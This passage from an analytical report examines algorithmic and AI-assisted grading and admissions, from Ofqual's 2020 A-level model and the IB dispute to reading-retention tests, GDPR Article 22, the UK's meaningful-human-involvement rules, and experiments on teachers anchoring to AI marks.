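| D | 88.8% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 92.3% | 29–32 |
| E | 95.5% | 95.9% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 33–34 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 35 |

(Ofqual prints 22.7% for an A because two of its figures change between one step and the next, but every student still gets the same grade.)

The boards then placed all students on a scale with 100 points per grade, so they could shift the boundaries nationally if a subject's results came out too high or too low. An A started at 500 points and an E at 100. The student ranked 9th in this class has about 492 points, so a small shift would give her an A. The student ranked 35th has about 46 and would almost certainly stay on a U.

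This calculation doesn't use the teachers' grades. Even if her teacher had given the 35th student a D, she would still fail because a few students before her had failed. Suppose each of the 35 really had a 3.1% chance of failing the exam. About one such class in three would have no failures (0.969³⁵ ≈ 0.33), yet the model would fail one student in every such class. The national number of fails could be about right even if many of the students the model failed would have passed the exam.

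A strong student at a weak school had the opposite problem. Suppose nobody at a school had got an A* in three years, and one student in a class of 25 was in the top tenth by GCSE results. She would add about a third of an A* to the school's prediction, which would round down to none, so she would get an A at best unless the national adjustment helped her. Ofqual stresses that no student's own earlier results dictated her grade. That put this student at a disadvantage, because her own results were the main evidence that she differed from the school's previous students.

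### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

Past results say little about a class of four. Ofqual measured the size of a class by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the school's entry in the earlier years:

size = 2 ÷ (1/students this year + 1/students in earlier years)

If the size was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model determined how many of each grade the class received. For sizes in between, the exam board mixed the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − size) ÷ 10. For example, a class of 8 at a school with 24 earlier students had a size of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30%.

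Teachers graded generously, so this favoured students in small classes. Small classes were much more common at A level, where 18.5% of students in the 2019 data were in groups of 15 or fewer, compared with at most 5.3% at GCSE. Before teachers submitted their grades, Ofqual simulated what would happen if they put 30% of students a grade too high. In the simulation, the share of A* grades exceeded the statistical prediction by about 0.6 percentage points across all A levels, but by 7.8 points in Latin and 12.8 points in classical Greek.

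Ofqual could have offset this by lowering grades in larger classes, but it decided not to because that would have penalised students for generous grades given to others. Students in larger classes were still at a disadvantage when they competed with those from smaller classes for the same university places. Because private schools tend to have smaller classes, the difference was bound to look like favouritism towards them.

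### Results day and the withdrawal

A-level students got their results on 13 August, and about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had given. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. But university offers usually depend on three A levels, and a single grade can cost someone a place. If the lowered grades had been spread at random, 77% of students with three A levels would have had at least one. The real share was probably smaller, since lowered grades tended to cluster in the same schools.

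Overall results had improved on 2019, with the share of grades at A or above up 2.4 percentage points. But students compared their results with what their teachers had predicted, and many could not see what they had done to deserve less. They had also had little chance to examine the method, because Ofqual (2020) had told schools in a letter that it would publish the precise details of the model only on results day.

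After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual stopped treating the calculated grades as decisive. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. The same rule applied to GCSE students, whose results came out three days later.

### What Ofqual had tested

The model had done fairly well in trials, in which Ofqual predicted 2019 grades from earlier years' data and compared them with the real results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. At GCSE, which has more grades, 12 of 22 subjects reached the same threshold. Ofqual judged the share of exact matches broadly comparable to the figures for human marking described earlier.

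Ofqual says the comparison holds only "when assuming that the rank orders submitted by centres are correct". In the class of 35, the students ranked 32nd and 33rd got different grades. If their teacher could not tell them apart, their order was close to random, and the trials did not count that kind of error. Such errors may well have been common, because teachers had to put every student in a single order, including those they thought equally good.

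Ofqual found little unfairness between groups. The model's errors depended only slightly on a school's share of girls, poorer pupils or pupils who spoke another language at home. The strongest effect in its tests on other subjects was in GCSE history, where the model overestimated the grade 4 pass rate by 1.6 points at a school with 10 percentage points more white pupils on free school meals. But these tests compared whole schools, and a school's total can be correct even if its best student's grade is too low and a weaker student's is too high.

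Schools' real results also changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model's predictions did. Ofqual took this as a sign that the model would not widen gaps between groups. It also means the model underestimated how much schools change, so students at a school that had truly improved would have received lower grades because of its past results.

### In defence of the model

Students had not sat their exams, and universities needed results by the autumn. The realistic alternative was the teachers' grades, which were too high overall and depended on how generous each school had been. The German teachers described earlier overestimated their students' English in much the same way. Giving everyone the higher of the two grades ended the complaints of students whose grades had fallen, but it favoured students at schools that had graded optimistically over those at more cautious schools.

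Ofqual compared its 2020 model to the checks that exam boards make on coursework, where they adjust a school's marks if its teachers have been too generous. The comparison is only partly right, because coursework moderators base their adjustments on a sample of students' work, while the 2020 adjustments were made without anyone reading students' work.

The defence explains why someone had to restrain teachers' grades across the system, but not why the 35th student in a class should fail. Ofqual could have used the same predictions to find schools whose grades looked implausible and then asked those schools for evidence. That would have been slow, and many teachers were working from home, but the final decision about each student would have depended on something she had done. Ofqual offered exams that autumn to anyone unhappy with a grade. It wrote that "we will never know" whether such students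 would have done better in the summer.

### The International Baccalaureate

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school-leaving diploma taken in many countries, also cancelled its exams that year. It had more evidence about individual students than England did, because they had already handed in coursework. Its model combined their coursework marks with teachers' predictions and an adjustment for each school's record. According to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*, the IB denied that this was an algorithm, declined to publish it and said that average scores were in line with earlier years. Similar averages show only that the model was not too harsh or too generous overall, since shuffling the grades at random among students would have produced the same average.

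In Norway, graduates and parents wrote to the education ministry, which asked the IB to explain how the grading differed from normal years (Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research, 2020). *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* (O'Hare and Amparbeng) reports that on 8 August the country's data protection authority issued a draft decision ordering the IB to redo the grades. Tobias Judin, the authority's head of international work, objected that the model had grouped students by their school's history "even though all students are different". In the University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR*, Judin calls this unfair to hard-working students who unexpectedly lose educational opportunities.

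The IB had until 21 August to reply. It adjusted some results and promised that nobody's grade would go down, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020). England made the same promise that month. Once students have their results, it is hard to correct mistakes except by raising grades, because lowering a grade that was too high would take away a place the student had already accepted.

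### Repeating third grade

Several American states make children repeat third grade if they read poorly. Florida's law, which took effect in the 2002–03 school year, became a model for others. Under that law, a child who scores in the lowest of five levels on the state reading test has to repeat the year unless she qualifies for an exemption, for example through a good enough score on another approved test or a portfolio of her work. Mississippi and Tennessee have similar laws with different cut scores and exemptions. Michigan dropped its retention rule in 2023.

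The state test measures how well the child reads at the time of the school's decision. The harder cases involve tests that schools buy for another purpose. One is MAP Growth, an adaptive test that pupils can take up to four times a year. It gives harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes. The *MAP Growth Technical Report for 2024–2025* (2026), published by the test's maker, NWEA, describes it as "not a summative assessment", that is, not an end-of-year test of what a pupil has learned. It is mainly for planning lessons, tracking progress, evaluating programmes and predicting results on the state test. NWEA adds that schools use the predictions to carry out "Read by Grade 3" laws. Schools could be using the predictions to find children who need extra help, which these laws also require, or to decide who repeats the year.

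NWEA's *Guidance for Administering MAP Growth Assessments to Improve Measurement Accuracy* lists deciding "whether a student advances to the next grade" among the ways schools use the results. NWEA responds with advice on running the test carefully. This improves the test, but it does not make a planning tool suitable for deciding who repeats a year.

### How good the predictions are

NWEA publishes studies that link scores on its MAP Growth test to each state's test. *Predicting Proficiency on the Florida Assessment of Student Thinking (FAST)* (2025) uses data from 37,791 students at 63 schools in a single Florida district. In third-grade maths, MAP Growth scores correctly classified 89% of students as proficient or not proficient on FAST. The students took both tests in the same spring. A prediction made in autumn would probably be less accurate, because children learn at different speeds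 during the year.

For third-grade reading, the spring cut score is 201. Pupils near that level typically gain 8 points over the year, so NWEA sets the autumn cut score at 193. Roughly half of the children who score 193 in autumn will gain less than that, so a child with that score has about an even chance of being proficient in spring, although a report would describe her as on track. Florida's retention rule uses a lower threshold than the one for proficiency, so the 89% does not apply to it. NWEA warns that the study is not the main reference for an individual student's likely result and refers schools to its score reports.

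Curriculum Associates, which makes i-Ready, another widely used diagnostic test, states its test's purpose more clearly. Its submission to New York State said the test's primary function was to inform teaching recommendations and placement (Curriculum Associates, 2022). It reported correlations with the state's tests of 0.79 for English and 0.82 for maths, above a recommended minimum of 0.70.

Those correlations are high, but not high enough to justify using an estimate alone to decide who repeats a year. Suppose a school holds back the lowest fifth of its readers, and scores on i-Ready and the state test are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.79. The two tests would agree on whether a pupil is in the lowest fifth for about 85% of pupils. But about 36% of the children whom i-Ready placed in the lowest fifth would be outside it on the state test. The 85% looks better because it includes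 all the strong readers, who were never at risk of being held back.

The meaning of a diagnostic score can also change when the company updates the test. When NWEA changed how its test chooses questions, pupils in a pilot scored higher on average in maths than those who took the older version, so it published tables for converting scores between the two. It also updated its national norms in 2025, and now tells schools to reconsider how they interpret measures based on those norms, including those used to identify pupils for extra help. A retention rule based on a percentile could apply to different children after such an update, even if their reading had not changed.

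Nebraska uses the scores more cautiously. According to the Nebraska Department of Education (2025), a third-grader who scores below the MAP Growth threshold can take a further reading test to help teachers write a reading plan. If the first score was wrong, she has taken an unnecessary test, which is much less harmful than repeating third grade unnecessarily.

### The rule against deciding on one score

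American testing organisations have long advised against basing such decisions on a single test result. Standard 12.10 of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), a joint publication of three associations of researchers, psychologists and test specialists, advises that a decision with a major impact on a student should consider "not just scores from a single test but other relevant information", as quoted in ETS guidance for California's state tests. The National Research Council had reached a similar conclusion in *High Stakes* (1999), a report to Congress on using tests for tracking, promotion and graduation. It named grades, teachers' recommendations and extenuating circumstances as the kind of information schools should add.

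A second source helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If a capable reader has a 20% chance of failing each of two such tests, and can move up by passing either, her chance of being held back is 4%. But a child who should not move up, and who has a 20% chance of passing each test by luck, has a 36% chance of passing at least one. Florida's exemptions work roughly like this. A diagnostic test is easier to justify when it can only spare a child from repeating the year than when it can make her repeat it.

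England's model shows that a system can follow the wording of the rule against relying on a single test score and still miss its purpose. The model used years of results and thousands of teachers' rankings, but in a large class, the only information specific to a student was her place in the ranking, and additional data about her school could not make up for that.

*High Stakes* also asked whether a decision would benefit the child. Even if a test identified every weak reader correctly, repeating the year might still be the wrong remedy for some of them.

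### Applicants and their files

In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using a system called GRADE to help sort applications to its PhD programme. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen had trained a statistical model on the admissions committee's earlier decisions to predict how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. Professors could then spend most of their time on borderline applicants. The developers reported that this cut total reviewing time by at least 74%. By the end of 2020 the department had stopped using GRADE, and critics had said it repeated the biases of past committees.

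GRADE predicted what a committee would decide, not who would become a good researcher. If earlier committees had undervalued applicants from little-known universities, a model that reproduced their choices perfectly would undervalue them too. To check for this, the department would have needed to follow students after admission, but it would again have lacked data on rejected applicants.

Virginia Tech gives software a smaller role. The university received a record 57,622 applications for autumn 2025, and each applicant writes four short essays. Previously, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third scored it if they differed by more than four points. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that it would replace one of the two people with an LLM-based system that its researchers had spent three years developing. If the human and automated scores differ by more than two points, a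 second person reads the essay. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) say that the system only confirms a human score and that people make all the admissions decisions.

Virginia Tech's system is closer to checking an examiner than to predicting a result, because the software scores what the applicant wrote for this decision. The narrower limit on score differences is also an improvement in principle, since a gap of three or four points now leads to another reading. But the check depends on the software and the reader making different errors. If both score the same style too low, their scores will be close and nobody else will read the essay. Virginia Tech says its researchers rigorously tested the system for accuracy and fairness, but the announcement contains no figures and no information on whether the automated score counts towards an applicant's total when the two scores are close.

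The time saved is easier to check. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment there, told Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, that the university would save at least 8,000 hours. Espinoza says a person needs two minutes per essay, so one reader per essay would take about 7,700 hours to read four essays from each of 57,622 applicants. That is close to the whole claimed saving, so the estimate seems to leave out the time people will spend on essays where the scores differ. The university also hoped to send decisions a month earlier, and Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported in January that thousands of American applicants would hear sooner because of AI.

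Other universities use AI on different parts of the application. At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, it provides "data points" about essays and school transcripts, and trained people evaluate every application. The university received many complaints in early 2025 when its student newspaper reported that software was evaluating applicants' grammar and style. At the California Institute of Technology, applicants who submit a research project answer a chatbot's questions about it on video, and academics then review the recording. The recorded interview gives the university new evidence, which is easier to defend than a prediction from old data, though it may favour applicants who are comfortable on camera.

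Stony Brook University has been testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters, which are meant to draw attention to events such as an illness or a death in the family. The summaries contain no scores, but they can still affect decisions, because an admissions officer who reads only the summary won't know what it left out. Stony Brook could measure this effect by giving some officers the full file and others only the summary, and counting how often their decisions differed.

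Shimabukuro (2026) gives the main argument for these tools, that software scores the ten-thousandth essay the same way as the first, and notes sceptics' worry that the software's score will influence the people who see it. Virginia Tech could publish useful evidence on accuracy, because a second person reads each essay on which the software's score and the first reader's are far apart. If the second reader has seen neither score, the university can count how often the second reader's score is closer to the software's than to the first reader's. It could also have second readers score a random sample of essays on which the first two scores agreed, to find out how often both were wrong.

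## When an advisory label becomes the decision

Virginia Tech says that people make all its admissions decisions. Many organisations that use automated estimates say something similar, and it is usually true in the narrow sense that a person enters the final decision. But if that person rejects everyone the software rates B1, the label determines the outcome. A policy that calls the label advisory is therefore weak evidence that staff treat it as advisory.

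### Four questions about how people use a label

An advisory label becomes the decision when the decision-maker looks at no other evidence. An admissions officer who never opens the writing sample and video that come with a Duolingo score has only the label to go on. The other evidence must also bear on the applicant's English proficiency. Two years at an English-speaking school are much better evidence of whether a B1 label is wrong than a good maths grade is.

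It also matters whether the decision-maker forms a view before seeing the label. Someone who has already judged an essay to be B2 can compare that judgement with a label of B1, but someone who sees the label first may read the essay looking for reasons to agree with it.

Lack of time and authority can also turn an advisory label into the decision. An officer who has to clear 500 files in an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each. If she needs a manager's signature to depart from the label, but not to follow it, she will probably follow it in doubtful cases.

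The last question, whether an officer ever overrides the label, is the easiest to answer from records, but the answer is easy to misread. Suppose software labels 500 applicants below B2 and is wrong about 50 of them. If officers overturn five labels, at least 45 wrong ones stand. If they overturn 50, those could be all the errors or 50 correct labels. A better check is to seed the pile with wrongly labelled files, much as exam boards seed their examiners' queues, count how many the officers catch, and correct the rest before anyone gets a result.

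A proficiency label can be advisory for some applicants and decisive for others in the same process. This happens when an office reads every file labelled B2 or above and rejects the others unread. The office could truthfully say that it turns down many applicants with good labels, but an applicant wrongly labelled B1 would still be rejected unread.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU has a similar rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, which is separate from the EU AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies could easily avoid this rule if one could calculate a score, another could act on it, and the first could say it had decided nothing.

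A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in December 2023. In the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), it set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

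1. There is a decision.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects her similarly significantly.

The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a "determining role", and producing it was itself an automated decision.

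The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. The bank would have to explain an automated decision but usually couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency knew, but would owe no explanation if its score counted only as a preparatory step.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person affected never complains. It allows them only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

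### An admissions office that requires B2

A university in the EU might use an English test marked by a company's software and reject everyone labelled below B2 without opening their files. Losing a university place seems at least as significant as losing a loan, and the label leads to rejection every time, an even closer link than in SCHUFA. If software alone produced the label, there is a good argument that the test company is making automated decisions about these applicants, whatever its contract with the university says.

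The GDPR's definition of profiling covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, which seems to include calculating a CEFR level from an applicant's essay. The company could argue that a credit score predicts behaviour from data about similar people, while a test-taker produces work so that someone can assess it. That difference is real, and a court might give it weight.

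How much of the marking people do would matter too. Duolingo's proctors only look for cheating, which probably doesn't make the score any less automated. Pearson's experts mark the content of some PTE answers, so Pearson has a better argument that its scores aren't solely automated. If examiners marked the whole test, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply, even if the office applied the same cutoff just as rigidly, because people would have done the evaluating. Article 22 therefore offers little protection against inflexible cutoffs in general.

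The office could make the label less decisive by reviewing other evidence of English for every applicant labelled below B2 and admitting those whose evidence was convincing. The judgment doesn't specify how many it would have to admit. A university that carefully reviewed 200 such applicants and admitted two would still have rejected 99%, perhaps because nearly all the labels were right. A court would have to examine how the university did the reviews, since the rejection rate would look the same if nobody had read the files.

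Relying on consent would be risky because an applicant who cannot apply without the test has little real choice about agreeing to automated marking. A university that used this exception would still have to let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

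The consequences differ from those in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, as describing a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British university can generally let software reject applicants if it tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. The Act is stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity.

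In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) published for consultation on 31 March, the ICO explained what it considers meaningful human involvement. It lists awarding grades among the decisions that may be significant. The person involved should review the decision before it takes effect, take account of the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. This has to happen for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Having people design the system is not enough either.

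Suppose a British exam board used hybrid marking, with people marking only a random sample of scripts and those near the pass mark. On the ICO's interpretation, the results of students whose scripts were marked only by software would be solely automated decisions. Data protection law could still permit those decisions if the board provided the safeguards, but the board could not rely on human checks of other students' work. Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker would be a separate obstacle.

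When software judges an applicant's level, rejecting everyone below B2 is not a human decision just because a person chose the threshold. A university could argue that it is, since the draft guidance treats some rules that people set in advance this way. For example, a business that decides which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and its system only carries it out. But the guidance's example of a lettings platform that evaluates would-be tenants is closer to the university's case, because B2 is a judgement about the applicant, while a card's type is a fact.

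*Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on recruitment, describes the same confusion among employers, most of whom thought their tools only supported decisions when the evidence indicated that the decisions were solely automated. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of their answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had the answers available and clicked the button. An admissions officer who only glances at files labelled B1 before rejecting them is doing much the same.

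The idea predates the new Act, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) noted existing advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. The details could still change, because ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, and the ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that its guidance will feed into a statutory code.

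### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

These rules assume that a person with time, authority and the student's work in front of her can correct the software. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the best test of that assumption in marking, a randomised experiment with 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw an exercise in a suitable subject that had already been given an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers saw a harsh mark, for a student who had four of the five answers right and deserved 8. The others saw a lenient one, for a student who had one right and deserved 2. The experiment also randomised whether teachers were told that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system.

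Each teacher then gave the mark she thought the work deserved. The researchers measured how far this was from the correct mark. The distance would be 0 for a teacher who fully corrected the error and 3 for one who left the 5 unchanged.

| | Correct mark | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

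When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate that this left the mark 0.30 marks, or 22%, further from the correct one, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.20 marks, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

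The averages in both columns are more striking than the gap between them. The page told teachers which answers were right and which were wrong, so they could work out the correct mark by counting. Yet the marks they gave were, on average, about halfway from the correct mark to the harsh suggestion, and more than halfway to the lenient one. Their marks were almost as far off when the suggestion came from a colleague as when it came from the software. If the suggestion caused this, an exam board that shows a second human marker the first marker's score has nearly the same problem.

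The experiment can't fully establish that cause, because no group marked the work without seeing a suggested mark. Some teachers may have thought that four right answers out of five deserved a 7. Goulas and colleagues do describe strong anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an online experiment registered for autumn 2025, includes the missing comparison. Schoolteachers mark several pieces of work, each with no AI mark, an AI mark alone, or an AI mark and a short explanation.

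The Greek teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1 on a scale from −5 to 5. The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the researchers advise caution about differences between these groups. An institution choosing reviewers would be unwise to assume that technical confidence makes someone a better check on software.

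The reason the AI label mattered is less clear. The researchers attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. But teachers in both scenarios rated the AI as less able than a colleague, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these opinions after marking, so some may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

Teachers might also take more care in a real exam, where a student's place depends on the mark, than in a survey whose incentive is a small charitable donation. But errors in real essays are much harder to see than a miscounted score.

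### Agreement between reviewers and software

Studies of working tools usually report how often reviewers accepted the software's judgement. *PyEvalAI* (2025) describes an AI marker for programming notebooks. Tutors in numerical mathematics checked its marks on 277 solutions, keeping 182 (66%) and changing the other 95. They were clearly not approving scores automatically, but they could see the AI's output, so the scores they kept may include errors they would have caught if marking from scratch.

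The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* reports on FeedbackWriter, which suggests comments on student essays to teaching assistants. The assistants agreed with 88% of its judgements on whether an essay met each item of the marking criteria. The software may have been good, the assistants may have deferred to it, or both. But in a randomised trial with 354 students, those who received feedback written with the tool revised their essays better than those who received feedback from people alone. The gain was comparable to moving from the 50th percentile to the 70th. A wrong comment would have harmed a student much less than a wrong pass/fail decision.

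Following software can also make people more accurate. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking they require. The model was right 95% of the time, and teachers who saw its suggestions tended to follow them and came closer to an expert's classification. Most of the model's errors were on questions that ask students to analyse. A teacher who had learned to trust the model on other kinds of questions would have had little warning that it was unreliable on these.

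Reviewers are sometimes right to defer to the software. If it is right about 95 borderline students in 100 and a reviewer working alone would be right about 85, following it prevents more errors than it causes. But the institution can then no longer say that a person independently checked each result, and the five students for whom the software is wrong lose the protection that human review was supposed to give them.

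### What other fields add

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, offers a better way to measure the problem. Participants make estimates first without AI and then with it. The study separates anchoring, a shift from their first estimate towards the AI's, from automation bias, measured by the new errors that appear after they see the AI's advice. It also tests whether time pressure makes both worse. An exam board could copy this design by having examiners mark the same essays twice, some weeks apart, first without the software's mark and then with it. The board could then count how many students lost a pass the examiner had originally given them.

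One easy remedy is to warn people that the AI can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which used a classification task outside education, 93% of people who had been warned later said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. This measures what people remembered noticing and is weak evidence of how many errors they corrected. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, doubts that a warning is enough. In Monash Business School's August 2026 article *AI blind spot*, she says teachers need to see how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing training to show them this, so its effect is still unknown.

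### Four safeguards and their cost

The most reliable way to stop a label from influencing a marker is blind marking, as in New Zealand. However, a person then has to mark every script in full. This saves no time if the exam previously had one human marker per script, but an exam that used two could replace one of them with software.

The examiner can also see the software's mark after recording her own. She might then notice that she skipped a page, which blind marking would not reveal, but she might also abandon a sound judgement to match the software. The exam board should keep her first mark and check how often, and in which direction, examiners change their marks. The Greek experiment gives a reason to prefer this order, but it didn't compare the two orders, so the size of the benefit in marking is uncertain.

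A test can also report a range instead of one level. An admissions officer who sees "B1 to B2" knows that the test has not settled whether the applicant meets the requirement. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a November study of handwritten university exams, gives the information needed for such a range. For most papers, the AI's mark was between about two marks below the human mark and just under one mark above it. If the AI gives 11, the human mark will usually be between about 10 and 13. If the pass mark is 12, an instructor should read that paper herself. The study recommends against replacing instructors for students near grade boundaries.

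The same study describes the AI as 0.68 marks more generous than people on average, but its range extends further below the human mark than above it, and the two are hard to reconcile. An instructor would have to find out which way the error runs before using the range, because a reversed range would send the wrong students' papers for review. Even a correct range helps only if people act on it, and an officer who always takes the middle of the range is treating it as a single label.

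Institutions could also require reviewers to give a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation. Many ask for one only when a reviewer departs from the recommendation, which makes agreeing easier. The reason should mention something in the student's work, such as "cannot link two ideas in a sentence", because a reviewer could write "agree with the software" without opening the file. In its draft guidance, the ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved, but neither the guidance nor the marking experiments show that written reasons reduce errors. Reviewers in a hurry may well paste the same sentence each time.

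An invented example gives an idea of the time involved. An exam has 1,000 essays, and a person takes ten minutes to mark each one. The software and the examiner differ noticeably on 200 essays, and the software's score range includes the pass mark on 250.

| Safeguard | Work for people | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blind marking of every essay | 10 minutes each | 167 |
| Human mark first, then the software's | The same, plus 2 minutes on each of the 200 | 173 |
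| Range, with blind marking if it crosses the pass mark | 10 minutes on each of the 250 | 42 |
| Written reason for every decision | 1 extra minute each, on top of any review | 17 |

The range takes by far the least staff time of the safeguards that include real marking, but it leaves 750 students with a result from software alone. Recording reasons appears to take even less, but none of its 17 hours is spent reading. If an institution adds a reason box and still gives reviewers only a minute per file, it will collect 1,000 reasons with hardly any more review.

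### Rules for teachers who mark with AI

Awarding bodies have begun to tell teachers how to use AI on work that counts towards a qualification. City & Guilds and NCFE have published almost identical guides, both called *Using AI with confidence*, for British schools and colleges that mark their own students' work. Under both guides, teachers stay accountable for the marks and must review every submission in full. Schools and colleges must train teachers, check the AI's output for errors and bias, and have a process for resolving cases where a teacher disagrees with that output. City & Guilds admits that full review may reduce the time saved.

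The guides therefore cover other evidence and authority well, but they are weak on the order of work. They have teachers review each submission to confirm that the AI's output is accurate, but include no instruction to decide on a mark first. A teacher could follow the guides carefully and still start from the software's number, as the Greek teachers did. As good practice, NCFE suggests a statement in the marking record showing how the teacher verified the output. This statement would be more informative if it included the mark the teacher had in mind before seeing the output.

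### The parallel with AI-detection tools

Ofqual already distinguishes evidence from decisions for software that estimates whether a student used AI to write her coursework. Its *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note from April, says awarding organisations should use such tools "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants" and should consider how often a tool flags honest students or misses dishonest ones. The note explains existing rules and doesn't create new ones.

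A flag alone is not enough to establish that AI wrote a student's work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students submitted work written by AI. A tool catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 19 (2%) of the 950 honest students. About 30% of the 64 flagged students are then innocent, even though the tool classified about 98% of all students correctly. A teacher can find out whether a flagged student wrote the work by looking at drafts, comparing it with the student's writing in class and asking the student to explain it.

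An admissions office could treat a label below B2 in the same way, as a reason to look at the applicant's other evidence of English. But an accusation of cheating concerns something that either happened or didn't, and the school has to justify it. An applicant near B2 may have no true level that more investigation would reveal, and a university is entitled to require her to show that her English is good enough. The university may also have much less evidence about her than a teacher has about a pupil.

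Extra checks can also take attention away from other work. Ofqual warns that moderators who concentrate too much on finding AI use may have less time for the rest of their job. An admissions office that reads every file below the cutoff will face the same pressure, unless it gets more staff or reviews fewer of the files whose outcome the label doesn't affect.

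## Reasons, appeals and the duties set by law

Careful review before results come out will still miss some errors, which students then have to spot. Suppose software marks a student's essay and she fails by one mark. She needs to know that software was involved, why it gave that mark, and how to get a person to judge the essay afresh. She also needs any correction to come in time to help. If a university acknowledges in November that she met its requirement in August, it may already have given her place away.

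Even telling a student that software marked her work can be difficult. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, notes that makers of learning platforms already advertise built-in AI grading. An instructor who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each must read and write 85,000 words for one assignment, so the temptation to use such tools is strong. Unless the university requires staff to record their use, it may not know which marks came from software.

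### What explanation methods show

An exam board can show how many marks each feature added if it uses a simple formula, but with an LLM it has to find this out by experiment. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the student's text, for example by removing words, and measure how the mark changes to produce a score for how much each word or feature contributed. Morley and Walland point out that these scores do not show how the software assessed words and phrases in combination.

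SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among several players. For an answer with two parts, A and B, the rule is

contribution of A = ½ × [mark for A alone − mark for neither] + ½ × [mark for both − mark for B alone]

Suppose two engines each give 4 marks to a history answer consisting of a claim and the evidence for it, and 0 to a blank answer.

| | Claim alone | Evidence alone | Both | Contribution of each part |
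|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine that marks the parts separately | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Engine that rewards the combination | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The explanations are identical, but the engines apply different weights. A student who left out the evidence would lose 2 marks under the first engine and 3 under the second, so a history teacher would want to know which engine had marked the exam.

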